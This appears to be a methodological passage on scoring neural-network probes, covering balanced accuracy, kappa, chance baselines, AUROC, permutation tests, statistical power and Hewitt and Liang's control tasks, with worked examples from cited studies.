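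Collot and colleagues describe a test set of 1,000 examples, 8.3% of them positive, on which one judge had a recall of 0.76 on positives and 0.85 on negatives, and another had 0.57 and 0.92. The second judge had the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the first had the higher J, the sum of the two recalls minus 1 (0.61 against 0.49), and so preserved more of any difference between models. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing among three judges by balanced accuracy picked the one that best ranked the models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

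Cohen's kappa is another score that puts chance at 0. It has the form

κ = (accuracy − expected accuracy) / (1 − expected accuracy)

where the expected accuracy is that of a guesser who gives each answer as often as the probe does, but at random. The example probe says "positive" 135 times (40 correctly and 95 wrongly) and "negative" 865 times. Such a guesser would be right with probability 0.95 × 0.865 + 0.05 × 0.135 = 0.8285, so

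κ = (0.895 − 0.8285) / (1 − 0.8285) ≈ 0.39

J is 0.70 for the same predictions. To see where the difference comes from, let π be the share of examples that are positive, q the share that the probe calls positive, and t the share for which both hold. Then

J = (t − πq) / (π(1 − π))

κ = 2(t − πq) / (π(1 − q) + q(1 − π))

The formulas for J and kappa both contain t − πq, which measures how much more often the probe's prediction and the label are both positive than they would be if they were independent. J divides this by a number that depends only on the true labels, while kappa's divisor also depends on how many positives the probe predicts. The two scores are equal if the probe predicts as many positives as there are (q = π) or if the classes are equally common (π = 1/2). Neither is true in the example, where the probe predicts 135 positives and there are 50.

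In the next table, the probe's recalls stay at 0.80 and 0.90, and only the share of positives in the test set changes. The table also includes precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall on the positives.

| Positives | Constant answer | Accuracy | Normalised balanced accuracy | Kappa | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
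| 50% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.895 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.899 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

In a probing study, the researcher often chooses the share of positives when building the dataset. A score that falls from 0.70 to 0.12 because of that choice is hard to use as evidence that a property is decodable. F1 also depends on which class is called positive. At 5% positives, swapping the class names raises it from 0.43 to 0.94.

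scikit-learn adds that kappa is for comparing the labels of human annotators, and not for comparing a classifier with the truth. Still, kappa's fall isn't an error. It comes with a real fall in precision, which matters a great deal to anyone who has to act on the alarms.

### Three conventions for chance

"Normalised accuracy" can mean several things, and the same predictions can get very different numbers depending on the convention.

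The formula above, which subtracts 1/K from balanced accuracy, is the one scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score* uses with the option `adjusted=True`. K should be the number of classes that occur in the test data. In one of Jiang's datasets, which counts open brackets in Python code, only 7 of the 16 possible labels occurred in 2,000 chunks. A probe that always predicts one of those seven labels has a balanced accuracy of 1/7, and normalising with K = 16 would give it a score of 0.09 instead of 0.

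Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, start from plain accuracy a and subtract the accuracy b of the best constant answer:

(a − b) / (1 − b)

They score models' answers rather than probes, but the same issue arises. In one task, the model looks up the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol, moves to the symbol just after it, and repeats this three times. The five possible answers are the four symbols and "null", which is correct when a lookup fails. In strings of eight symbols, lookups fail so often that always answering "null" is right 68% of the time. Subtracting 1/K = 0.20 would give this strategy a normalised score of 0.60, whereas subtracting b = 0.68 gives it 0.

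The formula is easier to interpret when written in terms of errors:

1 − (errors of the probe) / (errors of the best constant answer)

In the 950/50 example, the probe makes 105 errors and the constant answer makes 50, so the score is −1.1. The Qwen probe in Bonás and colleagues' study made about 158 errors and the constant answer made 2, so the score is −78. These scores correctly show that both probes make more mistakes than a constant answer would. But they are poor evidence that the activations lack the information, since the same predictions score 0.70 and 0.94 on normalised balanced accuracy.

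Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAtlas*, use the 1/K convention on another scale. They trained linear probes on networks that process EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Their tasks for controlling a computer by brain signals have between 2 and 40 classes. To average over these tasks, they computed

50 + 50 × (BA − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

so that chance is always 50 and perfection 100. On two classes this leaves balanced accuracy unchanged, apart from expressing it as a percentage. On 40 classes it turns a raw 60% into 79%. The risk is that readers take the result for a raw score, because "70%" on this scale means 0.40 on the scale from 0 to 1. To convert, subtract 50 and divide by 50.

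### When 1/K is too low

Some studies subtract 1/K from plain accuracy. This is safe only if the classes are equally common and nothing else about an example predicts its label. Jiang normalises probe accuracy this way for all three tasks, using 1/2 for parity, 1/6 for permutations and 1/11 for bracket depth.

On bracket depth 1/11 is 0.091, but a predictor that knows only the position in the string has an accuracy of 0.242. Each bracket changes the depth by exactly one, so the depth is odd after an odd number of brackets and even after an even number, which rules out about half of the labels straight away. Depths near the start are also low, because few brackets have had time to open, and depths near the end are low because the remaining brackets have to close. The normalised score of this predictor is

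(0.242 − 0.091) / (1 − 0.091) ≈ 0.17

with no knowledge of the activations. Activations often contain the token's position, so a probe could score 0.17 on a network that hasn't counted any brackets.

On Jiang's other tasks, position hardly helps prediction. It scores 0.500 on parity, which equals 1/K, and 0.177 on permutations, where 1/K is 0.167. The slight advantage on permutations comes from the first few positions, where only some of the six arrangements are possible.

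Replacing 1/K with the measured floor f in the same formula, giving (score − f)/(1 − f), corrects this. The correction makes little difference to Jiang's high scores. The lowest normalised first-layer score on bracket depth was 0.73, for an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads its input one step at a time), and using the position floor lowers it to about 0.68. The same change would lower a normalised score of 0.20 to about 0.04.

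Balanced accuracy alone doesn't solve this problem. It removes the advantage of knowing which labels are common, but the proof that guessing scores 1/K assumes that the guess is unrelated to the true class, and a guess based on position is related to it. The researcher should therefore also report the balanced accuracy of a position-only predictor next to the probe's.

Jiang's Python data show how much class frequencies alone can inflate plain accuracy. Most code is only shallowly nested, and the probes already reached 82% and 86% accuracy at the input layers of the two models. Plain and balanced accuracy differed by up to 0.55. Jiang reports both and makes no claim about how readable bracket counts are in absolute terms.

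### What balanced accuracy leaves out

Balanced accuracy gives every class equal weight, so each example from a rare class counts for more than one from a common class. In the 950/50 example, classifying one more positive correctly raises balanced accuracy by 0.01, while one more negative raises it by about 0.0005. A missed positive therefore counts as much as 19 false alarms. That may be reasonable when a miss is dangerous, but the ratio comes from the class sizes in the test set, not from a judgement about how harmful each error is. The score is also noisy when a class has few examples, as with the two unsafe responses from Qwen.

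Averaging recall over classes can also hide which classes the probe recognises. With four classes, a probe with a recall of 0.55 on every class and a probe with recalls of 1, 1, 0.2 and 0 both have a balanced accuracy of 0.55. The second probe identifies every example of two classes and few or none of the other two, which is a different finding about the network. Reporting the recall for each class shows this difference and takes only one line.

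The score also depends on the decision threshold. A two-class probe outputs a probability, and by default the software calls an example positive when that probability exceeds 0.5. Suppose someone raises the example probe's threshold until the probe catches only 30 of the 50 positives but flags only 10 of the 950 negatives. Normalised balanced accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.59, but precision rises from 30% (40 of 135 alarms) to 75% (30 of 40). The higher threshold is better for many monitoring jobs.

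Precision can be far lower even when balanced accuracy is excellent. The Qwen probe's 96.91% corresponds to about 160 alarms, of which 2 were correct. To predict precision in real use, one needs the share π of positives there, which is usually lower than in the test set:

precision = πr₊ / (πr₊ + (1 − π)(1 − r₋))

### When to use AUROC or recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

The ROC curve plots a probe's recall on positives against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under the curve. Guessing gives the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Youden's J is the curve's height above that diagonal at a single threshold, while AUROC combines all thresholds. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold with the highest J, using labelled data separate from the test set.

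AUROC is the better score when the threshold isn't part of the claim, for example when comparing layers or moving a probe to a new dataset. If the probabilities on the new data are all shifted upwards, every example may end up above 0.5. Balanced accuracy then drops to 0.50, even if the probe still ranks every positive above every negative and its AUROC is 1. On three EEG datasets in Kontras and colleagues' benchmark, balanced accuracy was typically 0.05 to 0.11 below AUROC, so comparing one paper's AUROC with another's balanced accuracy favours the first. (Taking 2 × AUROC − 1 puts chance at 0 and perfection at 1, but doesn't turn AUROC into J.)

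Like balanced accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on how common the positives are. Its own weakness is that it gives weight to thresholds nobody would use because they would raise far too many alarms. A monitor needs high recall at the false-alarm rate its operators can tolerate.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, report both AUROC and recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. They asked whether a monitor for rare misbehaviour could learn from a few positive examples, and compared training on many negatives with training on equal numbers of negatives and positives. With 1 to 10 spam emails as positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 and recall by 0.093 on emails from the same collection, averaged over the five best kinds of probe. On text messages, which the probes hadn't trained on, AUROC rose by 0.012 but recall fell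 by 0.031, so the extra negatives improved the ranking overall but made it slightly worse at the low false-positive rates that matter for a monitor.

Even a false-positive rate of 1% can be too high. If 10 in 1,000 examples are positive and the probe detects 6 of them, it also raises about 10 false alarms, so most of its alarms are wrong. Stating the rate per unit of time helps when a monitor runs continuously. Seizure detectors often classify EEG in 10-second windows, or 360 an hour, so a 1% false-positive rate produces 3 or 4 false alarms an hour.

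Kontras and colleagues therefore also measured how many whole seizures each model detected at given numbers of false alarms per hour. Across seven datasets, the model rankings on this measure had a correlation of only 0.61 to 0.81 with the rankings by AUROC. On one dataset, a network trained specifically to detect seizures ranked first on this measure, ahead of the model with the highest AUROC.

A paper can report its confusion-matrix counts, whatever its main score. From the counts 855, 95, 40 and 10, a reader can compute accuracy, both recalls, balanced accuracy, J, kappa, F1, and precision at any base rate. AUROC and recall at other thresholds require the probe's probability for each example, which researchers can publish as a file.

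## Telling a real score from luck

Guessing scores 1/K on average, but on a particular test set it can score well above that. Take 40 test examples, 20 from each of two classes, and a probe that has learned nothing, so that each answer is right with probability 1/2. For n examples and K classes, the probability of getting at least z right by guessing is

P = Σᵢ C(n, i) (1/K)ⁱ (1 − 1/K)ⁿ⁻ⁱ  summing over i from z to n

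where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of n. With n = 40 and K = 2, the probability of 30 or more right answers is 0.0011, so luck reaches 75% about once in a thousand attempts. The probability that luck alone gives a score at least as high as the real one is the p-value.

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, gave this warning to neuroscientists who decode brain signals. They trained standard classifiers on random numbers with arbitrary class labels and got accuracies of 70% and higher on small two-class datasets. They also published a table of thresholds, including these:

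| Test examples | 2 classes, p < 0.05 | 2 classes, p < 0.001 | 4 classes, p < 0.05 | 4 classes, p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 62.5% | 75% | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| 100 | 58% | 65% | 32% | 39% |
| 200 | 56% | 61% | 30% | 35% |

A score has to exceed these values, not just equal them. Guessing gets 25 or more of 40 right (62.5%) with probability 0.077, and 26 or more with probability 0.040. (Combrisson and Jerbi's running text gives 70% as the 0.001 threshold for 40 examples, but the 75% in their table is correct.)

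The formula works for a finished probe tested once on independent examples from equally common classes. It doesn't work for cross-validation, where each example is used for testing in one round and for training in the others, so the predictions depend on each other. Teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) therefore recommend a permutation test after cross-validation.

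In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) ran their whole procedure on random features to measure this effect. AUROCs from cross-validation varied 1.17 to 1.31 times as much as they would for independent examples. A test that should give false positives 5% of the time gave them 7% to 11% of the time. When Hai and Li treated five different splits of the same data as five separate experiments, the rate rose to between 22% and 32%.

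### Standard errors and intervals

The standard error of a score is roughly how far it typically lies from the score the same probe would get on an unlimited test set. The recall rₖ comes from nₖ examples and has variance rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ. Balanced accuracy averages K such recalls, so

SE(BA) = (1/K) √(Σₖ rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ)

For the probe with a recall of 0.8 on 50 positives and 0.9 on 950 negatives, this is

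½ √(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.9 × 0.1/950) = ½ √(0.00320 + 0.00009) ≈ 0.029

With two classes, normalising doubles the standard error to 0.057. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval for the normalised score of 0.70 is about 0.59 to 0.81.

The positives account for 97% of the variance, so another 950 negatives would hardly narrow the interval. Another 150 positives would roughly halve it. The calculation treats the trained probe as fixed, so it leaves out how much the score would change if the probe were trained on different data.

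The formula also breaks down when a recall is exactly 0 or 1, because it then gives that recall a variance of zero, however few examples it is based on. This happens with the Qwen probe in Bonás and colleagues' study, which correctly classified both unsafe responses in its test set. Brodersen, Mathys and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Mixed-Effects Inference on Classification Performance in Hierarchical Data Sets*, avoid the problem by treating every recall between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before seeing any results. After k correct answers out of n, the plausible values follow a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. For two out of two, 95% of that distribution lies between 0.29 and 0.99.

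One can get an interval for balanced accuracy by drawing many random values from each class's distribution and averaging them in pairs. For the Qwen probe, the interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.96. The observed 0.969 falls just outside because the interval omits the top 2.5% of the distribution. For the example with 50 positives, the interval for the normalised score is about 0.57 to 0.79, close to the result of the simpler calculation. The same draws give the probability that the probe is at or below chance.

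All these intervals are too narrow if the test examples come in groups, such as 2,000 tokens from 20 documents. Brodersen and colleagues simulated 20 people with 100 trials each, where the classifier's true accuracy averaged 0.75 but varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.14. Treating these as 2,000 independent trials gives a standard error of about 0.010, but allowing for the differences between people raises it to about 0.033.

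A grouped bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in a score when some test examples are related. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to predict whether an answer to a medical question was correct. Their test set had 100 facts, each with one correct and one wrong answer. They drew 1,000 random samples of facts with replacement, keeping each fact's two answers together, and computed the AUROC for each sample. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC was 0.802, and the middle 95% of the resampled values ran from 0.74 to 0.86.

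### The permutation test

A permutation test measures luck directly, without assuming a formula for how scores vary:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels and leave the activations as they are.
3. Run the whole procedure again, including standardising, choosing C and training, and record the new score.
4. Repeat the shuffling and retraining until there are N shuffled scores.
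5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one. If there are n of them, the p-value is (n + 1)/(N + 1).

The added 1s count the real labelling as one of the arrangements, because if the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the real labelling is just another random arrangement. Using n/N instead can give a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) reports that published genetics papers often understate their p-values by about 1/N. With the correction, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01 for 99 shuffles and 0.001 for 999.

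The correction limits false alarms when there is no effect, which is the purpose of a p-value. Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) describes an objection by Pesarin and Salmaso that, if there is a real effect, the real score doesn't come from the same distribution as the shuffled ones and shouldn't be pooled with them. This objection doesn't undermine the correction's purpose, because it applies only when there is an effect. With thousands of shuffles, the correction makes little difference.

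A small p-value is evidence only against luck. The probe may still have memorised which words go with which label, which control tasks are designed to detect. The effect may also be small, since an accuracy of 52% on 10,000 examples split evenly between two labels has a p-value of about 0.00003.

### Shuffling groups

Suppose the test covers 20 documents, ten of each class, with 50 tokens from each document. Tokens in the same document have similar activations and the same label, so a probe that does well by luck tends to get whole documents right. If the researcher shuffles the 1,000 token labels individually, tokens in the same document no longer share a label. The shuffled scores then cluster too closely around chance, and an ordinary lucky score looks significant.

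The researcher should instead shuffle the labels between documents, so that all tokens in a document still share one label. This limits the number of possible arrangements. With two classes of equal size, there are 184,756 arrangements for 20 documents but only 20 for six documents, so with six the p-value can't fall below 0.05.

The standard Python tool, scikit-learn's *permutation_test_score*, has a `groups` option that shuffles labels only among examples from the same group. This changes nothing when every example in a group has the same label. Lightrun's *permutation_test_score shuffling when a group enforces a specific label* reproduces a bug report describing this problem and requesting shuffling between whole groups. Shuffling within groups suits designs like the medical one, where each fact has one correct and one wrong answer. The shuffle then amounts to tossing a coin for each fact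 to decide whether to swap its two labels.

In Jiang's sequences every position has its own label, and neighbouring labels are related. One way to shuffle the labels is to give each sequence the complete list from another sequence of the same length, which preserves any relation between label and position. On the bracket-depth task, a probe that can read position from the activations would still beat guessing after this shuffle, and could approach the position floor of 0.242. A low p-value would then mean the real score is too high to come from position and luck together.

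### The cost of picking the best layer

Mishra and colleagues trained a probe at every second layer of four language models, or 13 to 17 layers per model. They tested the probes on medical questions in four writing styles and, for each model and style, reported the layer with the highest AUROC on the test set. As a check, they retrained the probes on shuffled labels. They found that the retrained probes' AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, and concluded that the real probes detect correctness.

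But a score from the best layer should be compared with best-layer scores on shuffled labels, not with an average over all layers. With shuffled labels, the best-layer AUROC averaged 0.557 across the 16 combinations of model and style, and ranged from 0.497 to 0.622.

This is about what one would expect. For n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the AUROC of a probe that is only guessing has a standard deviation of

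σ₀ = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊n₋))

or 0.041 for 100 of each. The highest of 16 independent guesses would be about 1.8 standard deviations above 0.5 on average, which is 0.57. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so there are effectively fewer than 16 attempts and the inflation should be somewhat smaller.

The study's main finding still seems to hold for textbook wording, where the real best-layer AUROCs averaged 0.775 and the shuffled ones 0.539. The evidence is weaker for clinical notes, where the averages were 0.631 and 0.578. The study gives only one shuffled result for each model and style, which isn't enough to show how often luck would produce such a gap.

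To correct for this, the researcher repeats the selection inside every permutation. After each shuffle, they train a probe at every layer, pick the best layer by the same rule as before, and record only that layer's score. They then compare the real best score with the best scores from the shuffled data. With a single held-out test set, the researcher can instead keep the trained probes and shuffle only the test labels, recomputing the AUROC at every layer and recording the highest for each shuffle. This requires no retraining, and it is valid because the test labels were not used to train the probes.

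Either version gives a fair p-value, but the best-layer score is still inflated. An unbiased score requires choosing the layer on validation data. When Mishra and colleagues chose each model's layer on textbook questions alone, the average drop in AUROC on the other three styles grew from 0.095 to 0.160. Part of that increase is luck, and part may be because different layers suit different styles.

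Testing many models or properties causes the same problem. In 24 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 71%. In Hai and Li's simulations it was 83% to 95%, because cross-validation had raised the false-positive rate of each test. They corrected for the extra variation and divided the 5% threshold by 24 (the Bonferroni correction), which reduced the chance to 3% or less. A permutation test needs at least 479 shuffles to reach the resulting threshold of 0.0021.

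### When a probe finds nothing

A high p-value isn't evidence that the activations lack the property, because the test set may be too small to reveal it even if the probe is flexible enough to find it. The power of a statistical test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size.

Hai and Li show how to calculate power for AUROC. With n test examples, half of them positive, σ₀ is about 1/√(3n). To detect an effect 80% of the time with a 5% false-positive rate, one needs

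AUROC − 0.5 ≥ (1.645 + 0.842) / √(3n)

Guessing scores more than 1.645 standard errors above chance 5% of the time, so that is the threshold. A probe's true accuracy must be another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold for its score to exceed it on 80% of test sets.

| True AUROC | Balanced test examples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | about 206 |
| 0.55 | about 824 |
| 0.52 | about 5,150 |

The medical study's 200 examples are therefore just about enough to detect an AUROC of 0.60, but they would miss an AUROC of 0.55 about two-thirds of the time.

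Hai and Li study whether models encode attributes such as gender or religion. When every sentence mentioned the attribute (with "man" or "woman", for example), their probes had AUROCs of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of six models and four attributes. When only 30% of the sentences mentioned it and the rest had random labels, AUROCs on the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

Most of this drop follows from how AUROC works. Let α be the share of sentences that mention the attribute, and suppose the probe separates those perfectly and gives the others scores in between. In a random pair of one positive and one negative, at least one mentions the attribute with probability α(2 − α), and the probe then ranks the two correctly. Otherwise it is right half the time. So

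AUROC = 0.5 + α(2 − α)/2

For α = 0.3 this gives 0.755, slightly above what the trained probes achieved. For α = 0.05 it gives 0.549, and an audit on 100 test sentences would reach significance only about one time in five, even though the model separates the marked sentences perfectly. Hai and Li recommend calling a non-significant result in this case "underpowered", not "unbiased".

These sample sizes are minimums, because they assume the best possible probe. In simulations with weak signals, trained probes needed an α 2 to 2.5 times as large as the theory requires. For AUROCs pooled over cross-validation, Hai and Li multiply σ₀ by 1.4, which nearly doubles the number of examples needed.

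The choice of score also affects statistical power. *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2021) found that testing a classifier's accuracy can be less powerful than using a test designed to detect a difference between two populations. Accuracy records only which side of the threshold each example falls on, not how far from it. If the question is only whether activations differ between classes, a direct test may detect a difference that the probe's accuracy misses.

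A null result is most useful when reported with a confidence interval. An AUROC of 0.52 on 200 independent, balanced examples has a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.60. This result is good evidence against a true AUROC of 0.70 for this probe, but not against one of 0.55.

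## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score far above chance on new sentences even if the network has done little to encode the property, because the probe may have learned the task itself. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, each word is labelled with its grammatical category. "The" is always a determiner, and "of" is nearly always a preposition. If the activations identify the current word, a probe can memorise the tag for each word. This also works on separate test sentences, because they contain most of the same words. A permutation test doesn't detect the problem, because the high score isn't due to luck.

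Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argued that if the activations preserve the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. To measure how much language researchers' probes could learn by themselves, they trained them on a control task with random labels, which the probes could get right only by memorising.

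### Building the control task

Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with 45 part-of-speech tags, and activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their method has five steps:

1. List every distinct word in the text. (Linguists call a distinct word a word type.)
2. For each word type, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with the frequencies that the tags have in the real data.
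3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, in training and test sentences alike, whatever the context.
4. Train a new probe of the same kind, with the same settings, on the same activations and the random tags.
5. Score it on the test sentences and compute

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a control task randomly assigns "dog" the tag for past-tense verbs, every "dog" in the data is labelled as a past-tense verb. The network can't have encoded these labels, because the researchers made them up after the network was trained. A probe can predict them only by identifying each word from the activations and memorising its tag.

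Drawing from the real frequencies makes the two tasks about equally easy to guess, but only about, because a single draw can matter a lot for a very common word. If "the" makes up 5% of the text, whichever tag it gets becomes 5 percentage points more common, so it is worth repeating the control with several random draws.

Even a perfect memory can't reach 100% on the control, because some test words never occurred in training. If a share s of the test words did occur in training, and guessing is right on a share c of the others, the ceiling is

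s + (1 − s)c

For example, this is 0.956 when s = 0.95 and c = 0.12. If no test word occurred in training, s is 0 and memorising is no better than guessing.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for a task in which the probe has to find the word that a given word grammatically depends on. In "dogs bark", for example, "dogs" depends on "bark". The answer is a position in the sentence, so they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: choose the word itself, choose the first word of the sentence, or choose the last.

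### How much the probes could memorise

The results for part-of-speech tagging, in percent, were as follows:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags, but it is much better at memorising random ones. Its small lead is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes some of the information nonlinearly. The linear probe also memorised a lot, so restricting a probe to weighted sums doesn't fully prevent memorisation. Memorising is easier than the size of the vocabulary suggests, because a few frequent words make up much of any text.

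Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, was then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity. It slightly lowered the MLP's selectivity. Hewitt and Liang point out that methods for closing the gap between training and test accuracy may not make a probe selective. A probe that memorises a tag for each word can apply the same tags to the test sentences, so this memorisation doesn't create such a gap.

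Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the MLP's accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for tagging, and the right penalty on large weights could raise it on both tasks. But these methods worked only at some settings, and the linear probe was more selective without such tuning.

On sentence structure, Hewitt and Liang used a bilinear probe in place of the linear one. It scores a pair of words by multiplying one word's vector, a matrix of learned weights and the other word's vector. With default settings, it scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6. Here dropout did help, and raised selectivity to 16.7. (The paper's running text gives 16.7 for the default settings, but its table of results shows that this is the figure with dropout.)

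The large MLP scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control, so its selectivity was −0.7. The control assigns each word one of three fixed rules, which may be easier to learn than English grammar, so a good probe can score higher on the control even if ELMo encodes information about sentence structure. MLPs remained the most accurate probes on the real task after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity, which suggests that a bilinear probe can't extract some of this information.

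Selectivity measures what a probe could have memorised rather than what it did, so a probe with low selectivity may still owe its score to a genuine encoding of the property. Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten MLPs. The MLPs often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "-s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, and the linear probes did so much less. Hewitt and Liang hypothesise that the activations mark plurals and proper nouns separately and that the MLP combines the two marks. In that case, the MLP would be constructing a category that the network hadn't formed.

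### Accuracy and selectivity can rank layers differently

Earlier studies had found that probes for part of speech did better on ELMo's first layer (ELMo1) than on its second (ELMo2). Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks. They added Proj0, an untrained network of the same type that takes ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The control column in this table is the accuracy minus the selectivity:

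| Activations | Linear: real tags | Linear: random tags | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real tags | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

ELMo1 has the highest accuracy with both probes, and ELMo2 has the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use a word's identity to predict its tag, and that this identity is easier to read from ELMo1 because ELMo1 is closer to the word vectors. A linear probe on ELMo2 is about as accurate on the real tags as one on Proj0, an untrained network, but about 10 points less accurate on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang infer that the ELMo2 probe must predict the real tags from something the network learned in training other than word identity.

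This inference is plausible but indirect. Recalling a random tag requires identifying the exact word, while many real tags can be predicted from coarser information, such as whether the word ends in "-ly". ELMo2 may have kept the coarser information and lost some of the detail that identifies individual words, without encoding parts of speech any better than ELMo1.

The pattern is also less consistent than the paper's text suggests. On sentence structure, the bilinear probe was both more selective (6.7 against 6.2) and more accurate on ELMo1 than on ELMo2. Only the MLP was more selective on ELMo2 on that task (1.4, against −1.0 on ELMo1).

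### Shuffled labels are a different test

In a control task, every occurrence of "dog" has the same random tag. If a researcher instead shuffles the labels example by example, one "dog" may be labelled a verb and the next an adjective. Nothing a probe learns from these labels helps it on the test set, so its expected balanced accuracy there is 1/K, the same as for a guess that ignores the input. This is true even of a large MLP that has memorised all its training examples.

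| | One random label per word type | Labels shuffled by example |
|---|---|---|
| Do repeated words keep their label? | Yes | No |
| Does memorising help on the test set? | Yes, if the words recur there | No |
| Expected score of a very flexible probe | Near the ceiling | The floor |
| Explanation that a low score helps rule out | Memorised words | Luck and label frequencies |

Hewitt and Liang drew this distinction, but later papers often blur it. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which fits both procedures. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, cite Hewitt and Liang and report selectivity, but they permuted the labels. Their MLP probe used activations for two country names to predict whether the countries share a border. It scored 0.81 to 0.87 on the original labels, depending on the language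 model, and 0.49 to 0.52 on the permuted labels.

Any probe would get 0.5, so the score doesn't show whether the MLP had learned facts about individual countries, for example that islands have few neighbours and China has many. One could test whether the MLP can memorise countries by giving each country a random label and assigning every pair the label of its first country. The same countries occur in training and test pairs, so a probe that had memorised their labels would score well.

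*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports a similar test on 13 models. A three-class probe had accuracies of 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones. The paper concludes that the probe depends on meaningful labels and doesn't simply separate arbitrary classes. The shuffled score is good evidence that the real labels matter. But it doesn't show whether the probe could learn arbitrary classes, because a probe that could would also score about 0.33 on shuffled labels.

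Jiang's control is a careful version of the shuffled-label test, though Jiang presents it as a selectivity test in the manner of Hewitt and Liang. It swaps whole lists of labels between sequences, so position can still help to predict them. Over ten shuffles and three trained networks, the control probes' average accuracies stayed between 0.498 and 0.502 on parity, 0.242 and 0.243 on bracket depth, and 0.175 and 0.179 on permutations. These are almost exactly the scores of the position-only predictors, while the probes trained on the real labels scored 0.94 or more.

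Jiang's control therefore rules out luck, label frequencies and position as explanations for the high scores. It doesn't measure how much the probes could memorise, and it would have given the same result for far more flexible probes. Memorising whole inputs is a minor worry in this study. There are over a million possible strings of twenty 0s and 1s, so a test string will seldom begin with the same twenty symbols as a training string. A greater worry is that the probe computes the label from something simpler, such as the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Shuffling can't detect that, because it also destroys the relation between those numbers and the label.

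When a paper reports selectivity, readers can check whether repeated units keep the same random label and whether they occur in both the training and test data. If a flexible probe scores exactly at chance on the control task, one of these conditions probably isn't met.

### Objections to selectivity

Hewitt and Liang treat control accuracy as a sign of the probe's own ability. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They ran the same part-of-speech task and the same control on the trained network and on a copy with all its weights randomised. They used a linear probe, an MLP and a prompting method, which trains vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag.

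| Method | Network | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | trained | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| MLP | trained | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Prompting | trained | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Linear | reset | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| MLP | reset | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Prompting | reset | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |

Control accuracy was 13 to 67 points lower on the reset network than on the trained one, so it depends on the network as well as the method. Selectivity on the trained network and accuracy on the reset network also rank the methods differently. Prompting has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it learns the most by itself, but on the reset network it barely beats the 12.58 scored by always naming the most common tag. The linear probe and the MLP learn much more there.

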